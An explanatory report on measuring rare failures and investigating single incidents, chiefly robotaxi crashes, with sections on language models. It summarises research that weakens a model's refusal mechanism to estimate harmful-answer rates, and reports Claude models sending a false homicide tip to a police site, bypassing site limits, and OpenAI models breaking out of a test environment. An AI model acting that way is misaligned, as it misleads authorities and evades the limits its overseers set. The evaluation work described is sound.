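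P(collision) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(collision, given the last stage).

Six factors of one in ten multiply to one in a million, and an evaluator can estimate each factor from a modest sample:

1. Run N random simulations and record how close each one came to a collision.
2. Keep the closest 10%, and use the largest distance among them as a limit.
3. Make small random changes to these simulations, in a way that respects how common each situation is, and reject any change that takes the car beyond the limit. Continue until there are N simulations again.
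4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the simulations end in a collision.
5. Multiply that final percentage by 10% for each earlier stage.

If all the simulations were independent, about 5,400 per stage, or 32,000 in total, would be enough to estimate the one-in-a-million probability to within 10%. In practice, many are altered copies of the same few simulations, so the evaluator needs more.

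*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to chatbots. The method uses the vocabulary of a second language model to turn a list of random numbers into a prompt, and small changes to the numbers produce related prompts. Eshra and colleagues measured how often ten openly available models gave extremely long or repetitive answers, and tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long answers only. The method needed as few as 200 prompts. It requires a graded score, such as the length of the answer, because a "harmful" or "harmless" label provides no intermediate stages. The results changed with the model that supplied the vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

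### Complete driving systems in simulated traffic

Researchers had used importance sampling for simple lane changes and car-following before O'Kelly and colleagues applied it to complete driving programs in 2018. One of these programs steered from camera images. The simulation included the tested car and five others on about two kilometres of a Californian motorway. To make the other cars behave realistically, the team trained AI models on recordings of real motorway traffic. They counted a drive as dangerous if the time-to-collision fell below a set limit.

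They looked for a good test distribution with the cross-entropy method. It runs a batch of simulations, picks out the most dangerous 1% or so, shifts the distribution of the other cars' positions, speeds and driving habits towards those cases, and repeats. In the resulting traffic, other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster. Dangerous events became 2 to 20 times as common as in ordinary simulations.

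The method saved less simulation than that range suggests. For the rarest event in one experiment, which happened in one or two drives per 100,000, the weighted estimate from 100,000 simulations was about as precise as an ordinary estimate from 250,000. But the search for the test distribution had already used 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations, so ordinary sampling would have needed fewer simulations overall. The search is more worthwhile when the event is much rarer or when engineers can reuse the distribution. It also gives engineers a collection of dangerous drives, ranked by how likely each would be in normal traffic.

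### The University of Michigan assessment

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose two tests that outside evaluators can run without access to a car's software (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, 2026). In *Part II* (2026), they apply both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program.

Their Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving exam. It covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, with 33 to 99 cases per skill and three runs of each case. A system fails a skill if it has a single collision. Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14. It never hit the pedestrian in 150 runs at a marked crossing, but it hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs without a marked crossing. It also failed unprotected left turns, although only 2.6% of those runs ended in a collision.

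The researchers chose more cases from riskier situations and did not reweight the results, so these percentages are not crash rates for normal driving. The exam is meant to show whether a car has a skill, and the researchers assume that a car that passes one case would pass similar ones.

The Driving Intelligence Test does estimate a crash rate. The car drives laps of a simulated town among vehicles that behave like human drivers and occasionally make human mistakes. At each moment, the simulator does the following:

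1. It finds the probability, in natural traffic, of each manoeuvre that a nearby vehicle could make.
2. It multiplies this by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash with the tested car. A model of a human driver stands in for the car's software in this estimate.
3. It selects the vehicle with the highest total and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely. The other vehicles drive naturally.
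4. It divides the natural probability of the manoeuvre that the vehicle makes by its probability in the test.

The weight of a lap is the product of all these ratios. Suppose a driver in natural traffic would cut in dangerously at one such moment in 10,000, and the simulator raises this to one in ten. If the driver cuts in and causes a crash, the crash counts as 0.001 of a crash. If the driver doesn't cut in, the lap's weight is multiplied by 1.11. The average of the weighted crashes over all laps therefore estimates the crash rate per lap in natural traffic, even though the test traffic was much more dangerous.

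After about 3,500 laps, the estimate for Autoware.Universe was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million miles. Ordinary simulation would also have worked for software this poor, since it would crash about 100 times in 33,000 miles. At the human rate, 100 crashes would take 33 million miles, so importance sampling becomes much more useful as cars improve.

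The laps also revealed a fault that the exam could easily have missed. If another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at one precise position relative to the car, Autoware.Universe replanned its route and got stuck. The developers later fixed the fault. A failure this sensitive to position is a reason to doubt that passing one case guarantees success in similar ones.

### Rare outputs from language models

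A language model can fail because it receives an unusual prompt or because it happens to give an unusual answer to a common one. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied unusual prompts in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using three very small models and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of English words. The rare event was the model predicting one particular token (a word or part of a word) next.

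For each model and kind of prompt, they ran about 4.3 billion prompts to measure the true probabilities. They then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 prompts. Ordinary sampling would almost never produce the chosen token with that budget. For the largest model, the typical errors were:

| Method | Typical error |
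|---|---|
| Giving the same estimate for every token | factor of 14 |
| Fitting a bell curve to the model's scores for the token and extending it | factor of 12 |
| Recombining parts of the model's internal activity, as if they were independent | factor of 9 |
| Importance sampling that changes each word of the prompt independently | factor of 7 |
| Importance sampling that allows for combinations of words | factor of 5 |

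Wu and Hilton also adjusted every method with a formula they fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. An evaluator of a real system would not know those probabilities, so the errors could be larger.

To study unusual answers, Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models and drew 10,000 answers to each request. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 varied answers, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five by this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

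Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by weakening the internal signal that leads it to refuse. They weighted each answer from the unsafe version by the probability that the original model would give exactly that answer, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each harmful one, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

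The two versions must stay similar because small differences in their token probabilities multiply over the length of an answer. If the unsafe version is 5% more likely to choose each of 200 tokens, the answer's weight is about 1/17,000. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the two versions' probabilities and let the original finish answers that the unsafe version had started. Their estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer samples and matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers.

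That comparison left out every request that produced no harmful answers among its 10,000 ordinary ones, which was 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. It therefore supports the method for probabilities of roughly one in 10,000 or higher, but does not confirm much smaller estimates, such as five in a trillion for one request to Microsoft's Phi-4.

The wording of a request can affect whether a model gives a harmful answer even more than chance does. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated probability of about one in eight million of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the most dangerous of 25 paraphrases, the estimate was 28%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when many users ask for the same thing in their own words.

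### A list of failures is not a failure rate

Importance sampling and splitting produce both examples of failures and an estimate of how often failures occur. People often confuse the two, but a search without known sampling weights produces only examples. If a red team tries 1,000 prompts and 40 break a model, the 4% is that team's success rate, and ordinary users might break the model far more or less often.

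The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team as a process that generates prompts, and asking how likely that process is to find a failure. The resulting probability is meaningful only for attackers who work the way the team does. Wu and Hilton explain that an evaluator can use a search to estimate how often failures occur in normal use only if they can calculate how much more often the search produces each input than normal use would. This is possible for some computer searches, but not for a group of people inventing attacks.

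The number of failures found can also be misleading. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once every 5,000 years of operation. Suppose one tester finds 50 such faults and another finds a single fault that causes a failure every five years. Repairing the 50 faults prevents one failure per century, and repairing the single fault prevents 20.

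A targeted search does not always find the important faults sooner than ordinary driving would. Suppose an evaluator divides driving into 100 types of scenario and tests each type equally, and a dangerous fault appears in only one type. If that type makes up 0.01% of ordinary driving, the evaluator tests it 100 times as often as ordinary driving would. But if it makes up 20%, the evaluator tests it only one-twentieth as often.

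Evaluators can sometimes estimate a failure rate without finding any failures. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but the codes behave like random numbers, so the probability of each one is easy to calculate. The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour in a similar way. If a catastrophe required 20 independent internal features to be active at once, each with a probability of 1 in 100, its probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰. This figure is correct only if the features are independent. In experiments so far, importance sampling has been more accurate than this kind of estimate.

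Engineers need the list of failures to repair a system, but someone deciding whether it is safe enough to release usually needs the failure rate as well.

### Exploding weights

In the example of the parked van, suppose the car had also hit a pedestrian in one of the 9,000 ordinary crossings. That collision would have a weight of 1.11, so it would count as much as 111 collisions at dangerous crossings. The estimate would rise from 2 to 13 collisions per 100,000 crossings.

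An evaluator can recognise this problem when a few results make up most of the weighted total. A common check is to calculate the effective number of failures, (Σw)² / Σw², summed over only the trials that ended in failure. For twenty collisions with equal weights, the effective number is 20. Adding the one ordinary collision reduces it to 1.4, because that collision has a much larger weight than the others.

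The problem is harder to spot if the heavily weighted failure has not happened yet, because the estimate is too low and looks more precise than it is. This may have affected O'Kelly and colleagues' test of the camera-based program. Their weighted estimates were 33% to 56% lower than the ordinary ones at all four danger limits they reported. Chance could also explain the gap, since the four results overlap and one ordinary estimate came from only about six events. The researchers had restricted how far the test traffic could depart from normal traffic, partly to keep the weights stable.

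Another safeguard is to draw some of the trials from normal use, which DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* calls a "defensive mixture". If half the trials come from normal use, no weight can exceed 2. The drawback is that fewer trials go to the situations where failures are most likely.

### A missed failure region

Suppose the evaluator had tested only dangerous crossings, but the car also hits a pedestrian in one of every 10,000 ordinary ones. The true rate would be about 12 collisions per 100,000 crossings, but the estimate would stay near 2. Testing more dangerous crossings would only make the wrong estimate look more precise, and the evaluator could not detect the error from the weights.

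The error shows only when a failure occurs outside the region the evaluator targeted. That failure could occur in the part of the test that comes from normal use, in a separate test by people with different ideas about what is dangerous, or on the road. In the example, there would be a 59% chance of at least one collision in 9,000 ordinary crossings.

The Michigan test could overlook some failures for a similar reason. It uses a model of a human driver to predict which manoeuvres are dangerous, so it may not increase the frequency of situations that people handle easily but the software does not. Splitting, like extrapolation from near misses, can miss failures that occur without warning. If repeated runs of a splitting test give very different estimates, some runs have probably missed an important route to failure.

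### A simulator that differs from the road

Even with perfect weights, the result is the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate on the road. In the Michigan simulation, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in real records. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than an independent prediction because the researchers had adjusted the simulated drivers' mistakes to match crash data. They also gave Autoware.Universe the exact positions of nearby objects instead of making it detect them, so the estimate of 3.01 crashes per thousand miles leaves out crashes caused by a failure to detect something.

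Differences between a simulator and the road are easiest to detect in events common enough to count in both. In their 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but the data give only 83%. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and meets the requirement.

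The engineers then run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and get a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. That interval covers only chance variation in the simulator. The 500 road scenarios are compatible with near-miss rates from about 1.8% to 5.0%, and more simulation cannot narrow that range.

The check is much weaker for severe failures. If a car crashes once in a million scenarios, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly include no crashes, and a simulator that wrongly made crashes impossible would match the road data. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat a failed check as a sign that the simulator or the road sample is unrepresentative, but do not accept a passed check as proof that the simulator is accurate. They also want evidence about the quality of its physical models and how engineers developed it, and they recommend repeating the check as cars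 collect more road data.

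## Investigating a single failure

A failure rate doesn't show why a particular car hit a particular person. Suppose two test fleets each have one pedestrian collision in 200,000 miles. In the first, low sun blinded a camera at a junction, and it will do so again on every clear evening. In the second, a cyclist knocked a pedestrian into the road a metre in front of the car, and no driver could have stopped. Both fleets have the same collision rate and the same 95% interval, 0.13 to 28 collisions per million miles. But a collision like the first will probably happen again, and engineers can fix its cause.

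Event-based analysis means investigating one failure to find its cause, how likely it is to recur and what would have prevented it. One event proves that a type of failure can happen, and a good record of it can reveal the conditions that triggered it. This works better for software than for people. A fault found in one car is probably present in every car that runs the same program. Engineers can also replay the recorded sensor data through the program repeatedly, which they can't do with a human driver.

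### The procedure

An investigator can work through five steps:

1. Reconstruct the event from recordings, physical evidence and witnesses.
2. Identify the cause by asking which changes would have prevented the failure or made it less severe.
3. Ask what a competent alternative, such as a careful human driver, would have done, starting well before the danger appeared.
4. Search the logs for the same pattern, including cases that ended harmlessly.
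5. Estimate exposure, meaning how often the system will meet the same conditions.

The second step usually turns up several causes. As an earlier section explained, the statistical significance of the death in Tempe, Arizona, depended on how many miles Uber's test cars had driven. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, didn't need the mileage to find the causes. According to Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, the NTSB cited an inadequate safety culture at Uber, poor risk assessment, and a safety driver who had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. An investigator who stopped at the safety driver would have left the company's procedures unchanged.

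The fifth step produces a forecast:

expected failures = encounters with the conditions × probability of failure in each.

Suppose the first fleet's cars pass the sunlit junction 2,000 times a year on clear evenings. A pedestrian is crossing on 2% of those passes, and in replays the software fails to detect 5% of such pedestrians. The forecast is 2,000 × 0.02 × 0.05, or two collisions a year at this junction. It covers only this one cause and depends on the accuracy of the replays, but it is far more useful than the interval from a single collision.

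### Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Five days later the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists a single report as the basis for the inquiry. The collision makes little difference to Waymo's overall record, which by June 2026 included seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected.

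The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report of March 3, contains the latest official findings. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign beside the school. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight, then stopped almost immediately. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause.

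Some of these facts differ from the early accounts:

- Police first put the collision at about 7:40 a.m., according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle*. The NTSB puts it at about 8:30.
- Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* reported that first responders had found no injuries, whereas Waymo later reported minor ones.
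- NHTSA's summary has the girl running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, describes a queue of stopped cars.

The last correction matters most because a line of cars beside a school at drop-off time is a visible warning that a child may step out.

Waymo argues in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car did better than a person would have. It reports that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl, and that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the company's peer-reviewed model. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If both drivers brake hard (at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity), braking about a quarter of a second sooner would account for the difference in speed. That is a believable advantage for a computer,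 but The Robot Report points out that the 14 mph figure is hard to verify because Waymo has not released a video.

Critics object to the starting speed, which Waymo's comparison holds at 17 mph for both drivers. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, argues that a careful driver would have adjusted earlier to the chaos of drop-off or taken another route. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, written after a visit to the site, says cars should creep past during drop-off. Scanlon (2021), which tested Waymo's software in simulated reconstructions of real crashes, also supports the principle, stressing the importance of avoiding conflicts in the first place.

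Waymo's figures suggest that the car could have stopped in time if it had been going slightly slower. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its initial and final speeds. For the Waymo, that is 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. The same braking would therefore have stopped a car travelling at just under 16 mph. By a similar calculation, the attentive human, with a reaction time of half a second to one second, could have stopped from 13 to 14 mph.

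| Driver | Speed on approach | Speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, as reported | 17 mph | under 6 mph |
| Attentive human, by Waymo's model | 17 mph | about 14 mph |
| Waymo, if slower | 15 mph | no contact |
| Attentive human, if slower | 13 mph or less | no contact |

The last two rows are rough estimates. They assume that the girl would have appeared at the same distance in front of the slower car, and an error of half a mile per hour in the reported approach speed would move the thresholds by about half a mile per hour. But on Waymo's own numbers, a human who approached 4 mph more slowly would have avoided the collision, while the computer did not, despite reacting faster. Driving 100 metres takes about four seconds longer at 13 mph than at 17 mph.

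Whether the car failed therefore depends on which drivers it is compared with. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, notes that many people speed in school zones and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. The Waymo did well compared with those drivers, but it may not have met the standard of the "careful and competent" driver in the British proposals.

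College Towns also says the car was speeding, because the limit in front of the school is 15 mph when children are present. But the NTSB places the collision about 40 feet past the end of that zone, where the limit was 25 mph. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, argues that the car was probably over the limit moments earlier. That is possible, since a car at 17 mph covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds, but gentle acceleration from 15 mph at the boundary would also fit the published facts. The car's speed log would show whether it was speeding inside the zone, and NHTSA said it would examine whether Waymo's cars keep to posted limits around schools.

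KQED reports, citing federal records, that this was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child. Two contacts are too few to reveal a pattern, so investigators should search the logs for every time a Waymo passed a queue outside a school. Suppose the fleet makes 1,000 such passes a day, and once in every 200,000 passes a child runs out too close for a car at 17 mph to stop. Waymo should then expect a similar collision every 200 school days, or every 20 if the fleet grows tenfold.

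### Cruise's robotaxi after the impact

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It then set off again to pull over, dragging her along the street. Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, compares its behaviour at five points with a human driver's:

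| What the robotaxi did | Comparison with a human driver |
|---|---|
| Accelerated towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk | The driver in the next lane made the same mistake |
| Did not react when that driver hit her | Barely arguable for a person who was not watching the next lane |
| Braked too late to slow much before impact | About as good as a person who waited until she was in the lane |
| Did not call the emergency services | A shocked driver might also have left this to a passer-by |
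| Drove off with her underneath | No reasonable driver would have done so |

Koopman thinks a well-designed robotaxi would have got all five right, but he expects most people to find the last one hardest to forgive. An investigator who compared only braking and impact speed would have missed that one.

According to Cruise's recall filing, the software misread the collision as a side impact and, as programmed, pulled out of traffic instead of staying where it was. Cruise estimated that, without a repair, an event with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be between 3 and 27 events over the 271 million miles that Waymo has now driven. The estimate came from the company at fault, but it shows how knowing the mechanism can narrow a forecast. Its upper limit is 10 times its lower one, compared with 220 times for a forecast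 based only on the fact that one event occurred.

The Santa Monica car did better at this stage. The NTSB found that it remained stopped until a remote worker, who had contacted 911, directed it to the kerb.

### A fatal crash involving a stationary Waymo

In January 2025 a speeding driver crashed into a line of cars at a San Francisco traffic light, killing a passenger in one of them. Another car in the line was an empty Waymo. According to Shaban, it was the first fatal US collision to involve an automated car with nobody in the driver's seat. Federal crash data do not record who was at fault, so a count of fatal crashes involving automated cars based on those data will include this one.

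Waymo's cars had driven about 33 million miles by then. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect 0.36 deaths from human drivers over that distance, so one death gives a p-value of 0.30. Investigating the crash is more informative than this calculation. Another car hit the stopped Waymo from behind in traffic, and a careful human in its place could have done nothing to prevent it, so the crash is almost no evidence about the software. In Scanlon's simulations, too, another vehicle hit the car from behind in every collision that Waymo's software left unchanged.

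Even if a crash has no bearing on what engineers should repair, an analyst comparing crash rates must keep it in Waymo's total. The human rate includes crashes in which someone hit a stationary car, so removing such crashes only from Waymo's total would make Waymo look safer than it is.

### From one school bus to many

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. School Transportation News reports that a Waymo in Atlanta passed one in September 2025, and that NHTSA opened an evaluation the next month. By November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 similar cases since the start of the school year, according to KQED. Nobody had been hurt, so an analyst counting only injuries would have found nothing to investigate.

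Waymo changed its software and issued a recall. Riggs argued that the individual cases differed and that Waymo was not entirely at fault in all of them. He also expected that the company "shouldn't repeat the same error twice" once it had patched the fleet. But The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the known incidents happened after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said the fix was fully in place. On November 6, 2026, the agency began examining whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives the number of vehicles as 2,895.

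Interpreting "most" requires knowing the exposure before and after the fix. Roughly three school months had passed before the fix and nine after it. If the fix had done nothing and the fleet had stayed the same size, about 75% of the incidents would have come afterwards. If it had halved the rate, 60% would have. NHTSA's statement therefore shows that the fix did not remove the problem, as a recall is supposed to, but not that it had no effect. Engineers would have to replay the later cases individually to learn whether the old fault survived or a different one produced the same result.

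### An AI model on real websites

Developers of AI models can also investigate single events. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case, a model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on July 18, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

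The company notified each agency and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting access reduces exposure in those evaluations even if nobody understands the cause yet, but it doesn't prevent the same behaviour elsewhere. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. A failure that nobody notices for weeks can happen again in that time.

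Searching the logs after one failure can uncover others. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic looked for similar events in its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, according to Fortune (2026). That is about one in 47,000 runs, with a 95% interval from about one in 227,000 to one in 16,000 if the runs were independent. This rate applies only to those tests and excludes any incidents the reviewers failed to recognise.

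### Nuclear precursor analysis

Engineers in other fields have formal methods for learning from one event. The US nuclear regulator has run its Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. A precursor is an event or fault that could have led to reactor core damage if other things had also gone wrong. Unlike the colour codes described earlier, which grade failings that inspectors find in an operator's work, precursor analysis also covers events that nobody is to blame for, such as a storm.

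Analysts start from a model of everything that would have to fail before the core melts. They give whatever failed a probability of 1, leave the remaining safeguards at their usual failure probabilities, and calculate the chance of core damage. Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two backup generators doesn't start. The other works, but its usual chance of failing is 5%. If both had failed, the staff would have had a 10% chance of not restoring power in time. The result is

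1 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005,

or one chance in 200. The analysts do not treat the second generator's success as certain, because it might fail next time.

The U.S. nuclear regulator classes an event as a precursor if it added at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, and as a significant precursor if it added at least a one-in-1,000 chance. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. No accident occurred, but the regulator's analysts later estimated that the damage had added about a 6-in-1,000 chance of core damage.

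We can estimate an accident rate by adding the probabilities that separate precursors would have led to an accident, then dividing by the operating time. If three precursors over 100 reactor-years have probabilities of 0.005, 0.0008 and 0.0002, the total is 0.006 expected accidents, or 0.00006 per reactor-year. Importance sampling similarly counts a simulated crash as a fraction of a real one.

The calculation can be badly wrong if the analysts have misunderstood the cause. If contaminated fuel stopped the first generator and the second has the same fuel, the second might have a 50% chance of failing, not 5%. The chance of the event leading to disaster would then have been ten times higher. A shared software fault raises the same problem in a fleet of robotaxis, because a backup program may contain the same error it is meant to catch.

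### The fleet-risk estimate after Lion Air

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then estimated what would happen if Boeing left the software unchanged. In outline, its method for assessing fleets multiplies

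flights × probability of the malfunction per flight × probability that the crew cannot recover.

The FAA forecast about 15 more fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the fleet's life, which it expected to last 30 to 45 years. That is one crash every two or three years. The FAA based this forecast on a single crash, without waiting for enough crashes to measure a rate.

The estimate depended heavily on the last factor. The analysis reportedly assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would react correctly, which implies about 1,500 malfunctions over the fleet's life. If it had assumed 90 out of 100 instead, the forecast would have been 150 crashes.

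The aircraft's previous flight had already given reason to doubt the assumption. The same malfunction occurred, and that crew landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. If crews failed only 1% of the time, the chance of a crash in two malfunctions would have been about 2%. After the crash, the FAA told airlines how pilots should respond, but on March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same malfunction and crashed, killing 157 people.

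Two crashes in three malfunctions are compatible with a crew failure rate from 9% to 99%. Even a 9% rate would raise the forecast to about 140 crashes. Other crews may have recovered from malfunctions that nobody reported, which would lower the rate. Evaluators should check each factor in a forecast against the event, and publish the forecast for several values of any factor that is mostly a guess.

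### Single cases in drug safety

Drug regulators have rules for when one case is enough to raise an alarm. During a US drug trial, the company must quickly report any serious and unexpected event if there is evidence that the drug caused it. The rules distinguish events by how often they happen without the drug:

| Type of event | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, and known to be a typical drug reaction | Serious liver injury; Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels | One case |
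| Uncommon in the people taking the drug | A ruptured tendon | One or more cases |
| Common in these patients anyway | A heart attack in an elderly patient | A higher rate than in a comparison group |

The company has 15 days to report, or seven if an unexpected reaction is fatal or life-threatening.

The arithmetic for the first row is the same as for a single crash. Suppose five people in a million develop Stevens-Johnson syndrome each year. In a trial with 1,000 patient-years, the expected number of cases is 0.005, so one case has a p-value of 0.005. Regulators avoid many false alarms by listing in advance which conditions deserve attention from the first case.

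Doctors also examine the case itself, checking whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether it faded when the patient stopped, and whether another illness could explain it. If the reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again, the evidence that the drug caused it is much stronger, and the FDA, the US drug regulator, accepts that a single well-documented case of this kind can be a signal. Doctors rarely repeat a dangerous dose on purpose, but engineers can safely repeat a robotaxi's failure in a simulator, then remove the suspected cause and see whether the failure disappears.

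The table suggests how to sort crashes. Careful drivers so rarely drive off with a person under the car that one case is enough to suspect a defect. Children run out in front of human drivers too, so the Santa Monica collision alone proves little, and an investigator has to examine the car's speed and braking or compare collision rates.

### Hindsight and publicity

People tend to judge decisions more harshly when they know the outcome was bad. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in medical cases. Each case had two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

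An assessor of the Santa Monica case who knows that a girl was about to appear will think 17 mph was too fast. A fairer test would show experienced drivers the footage up to the moment before she emerged, mixed with clips of uneventful drives past other schools, and ask what speed they would choose. If most chose 13 mph in every clip, the critics would be right. If they chose a lower speed only after learning about the girl, hindsight would better explain the criticism.

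Publicity influences which events are investigated at all. College Towns notes that in the same week as news of the Santa Monica collision, a driver in her nineties crashed into a grocery store ten minutes away and killed three people. That crash received mainly local coverage. Koopman expects people to keep judging each robotaxi crash by whether they would have avoided it themselves, and he admits that hindsight will bias those judgements. He thinks operators have invited the comparison by advertising their cars as safer than human drivers.

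An evaluator who investigates only famous failures may miss more harmful ones. In November 2025, a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on a teenage passenger's foot as he got out, and he went to hospital with moderate injuries. This event caused worse injuries than the Santa Monica collision, but far fewer people heard about it. Evaluators can keep news coverage from determining what they investigate by setting a rule in advance, such as investigating every injury to a person outside the car. They can also investigate a random sample of minor events to look for causes that have not yet done much harm.

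### Investigators with a stake

The company that built a system usually has the best data and the strongest motive to excuse it. Waymo recorded the Santa Monica collision, built the model of the attentive human and chose which result to publish. Peer review of the model doesn't show that Waymo gave it the right inputs in this case. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, asked Waymo to release the video so that outsiders could see what the girl was doing before she emerged. Regulators take a risk when they depend on a company's account. Cruise, for example, had to pay $112,500 in penalties for withholding information from them, according to Shaban's series on robotaxis.

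Excluding the company would make most investigations impossible, because only its engineers can explain the logs. The NTSB makes the company a party to the investigation but determines the probable cause itself. For the incidents it had found in July, Anthropic instead signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with its investigators. This arrangement is much better than a summary written by the company, although Anthropic still chose the investigator.

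Outsiders make mistakes too, often because they have fewer facts. College Towns relied on the wrong speed limit. Newton reported that the NTSB had concluded the car did not behave recklessly, but the NTSB's preliminary findings do not include that conclusion. Publishing the speed log and video would let people check the claims of both Waymo and its critics.

### Fixes that add new faults

A repair can fail to remove the fault, as with the school buses, or it can create another one. The software that brought down the Lion Air aircraft was a remedy Boeing had added to make the 737 MAX, with its larger engines, handle like earlier 737s.

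No simple rule about moving after an impact handles both the Cruise and Scottsdale cases. The Cruise car should have stayed still after hitting someone. In Scottsdale, the Waymo stayed on the passenger's foot until emergency workers lifted it off, but moving a few inches might have been the right response. A developer who tested a new rule only on a replay of the Cruise collision would miss this problem.

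Extra caution has side effects. Suppose a developer makes its cars brake whenever a gap between parked vehicles might hide a child. The change prevents one pedestrian collision a year but causes 50,000 more sudden stops. If one in 20,000 of those stops leads to a rear-end crash, the change will add 2.5 of these crashes a year. They will probably be less severe than the collision it prevents, so the change may still be worthwhile, but the developer has to weigh both kinds of crash to find out. Slowing down before reaching the parked vehicles might protect the child with fewer sudden stops.

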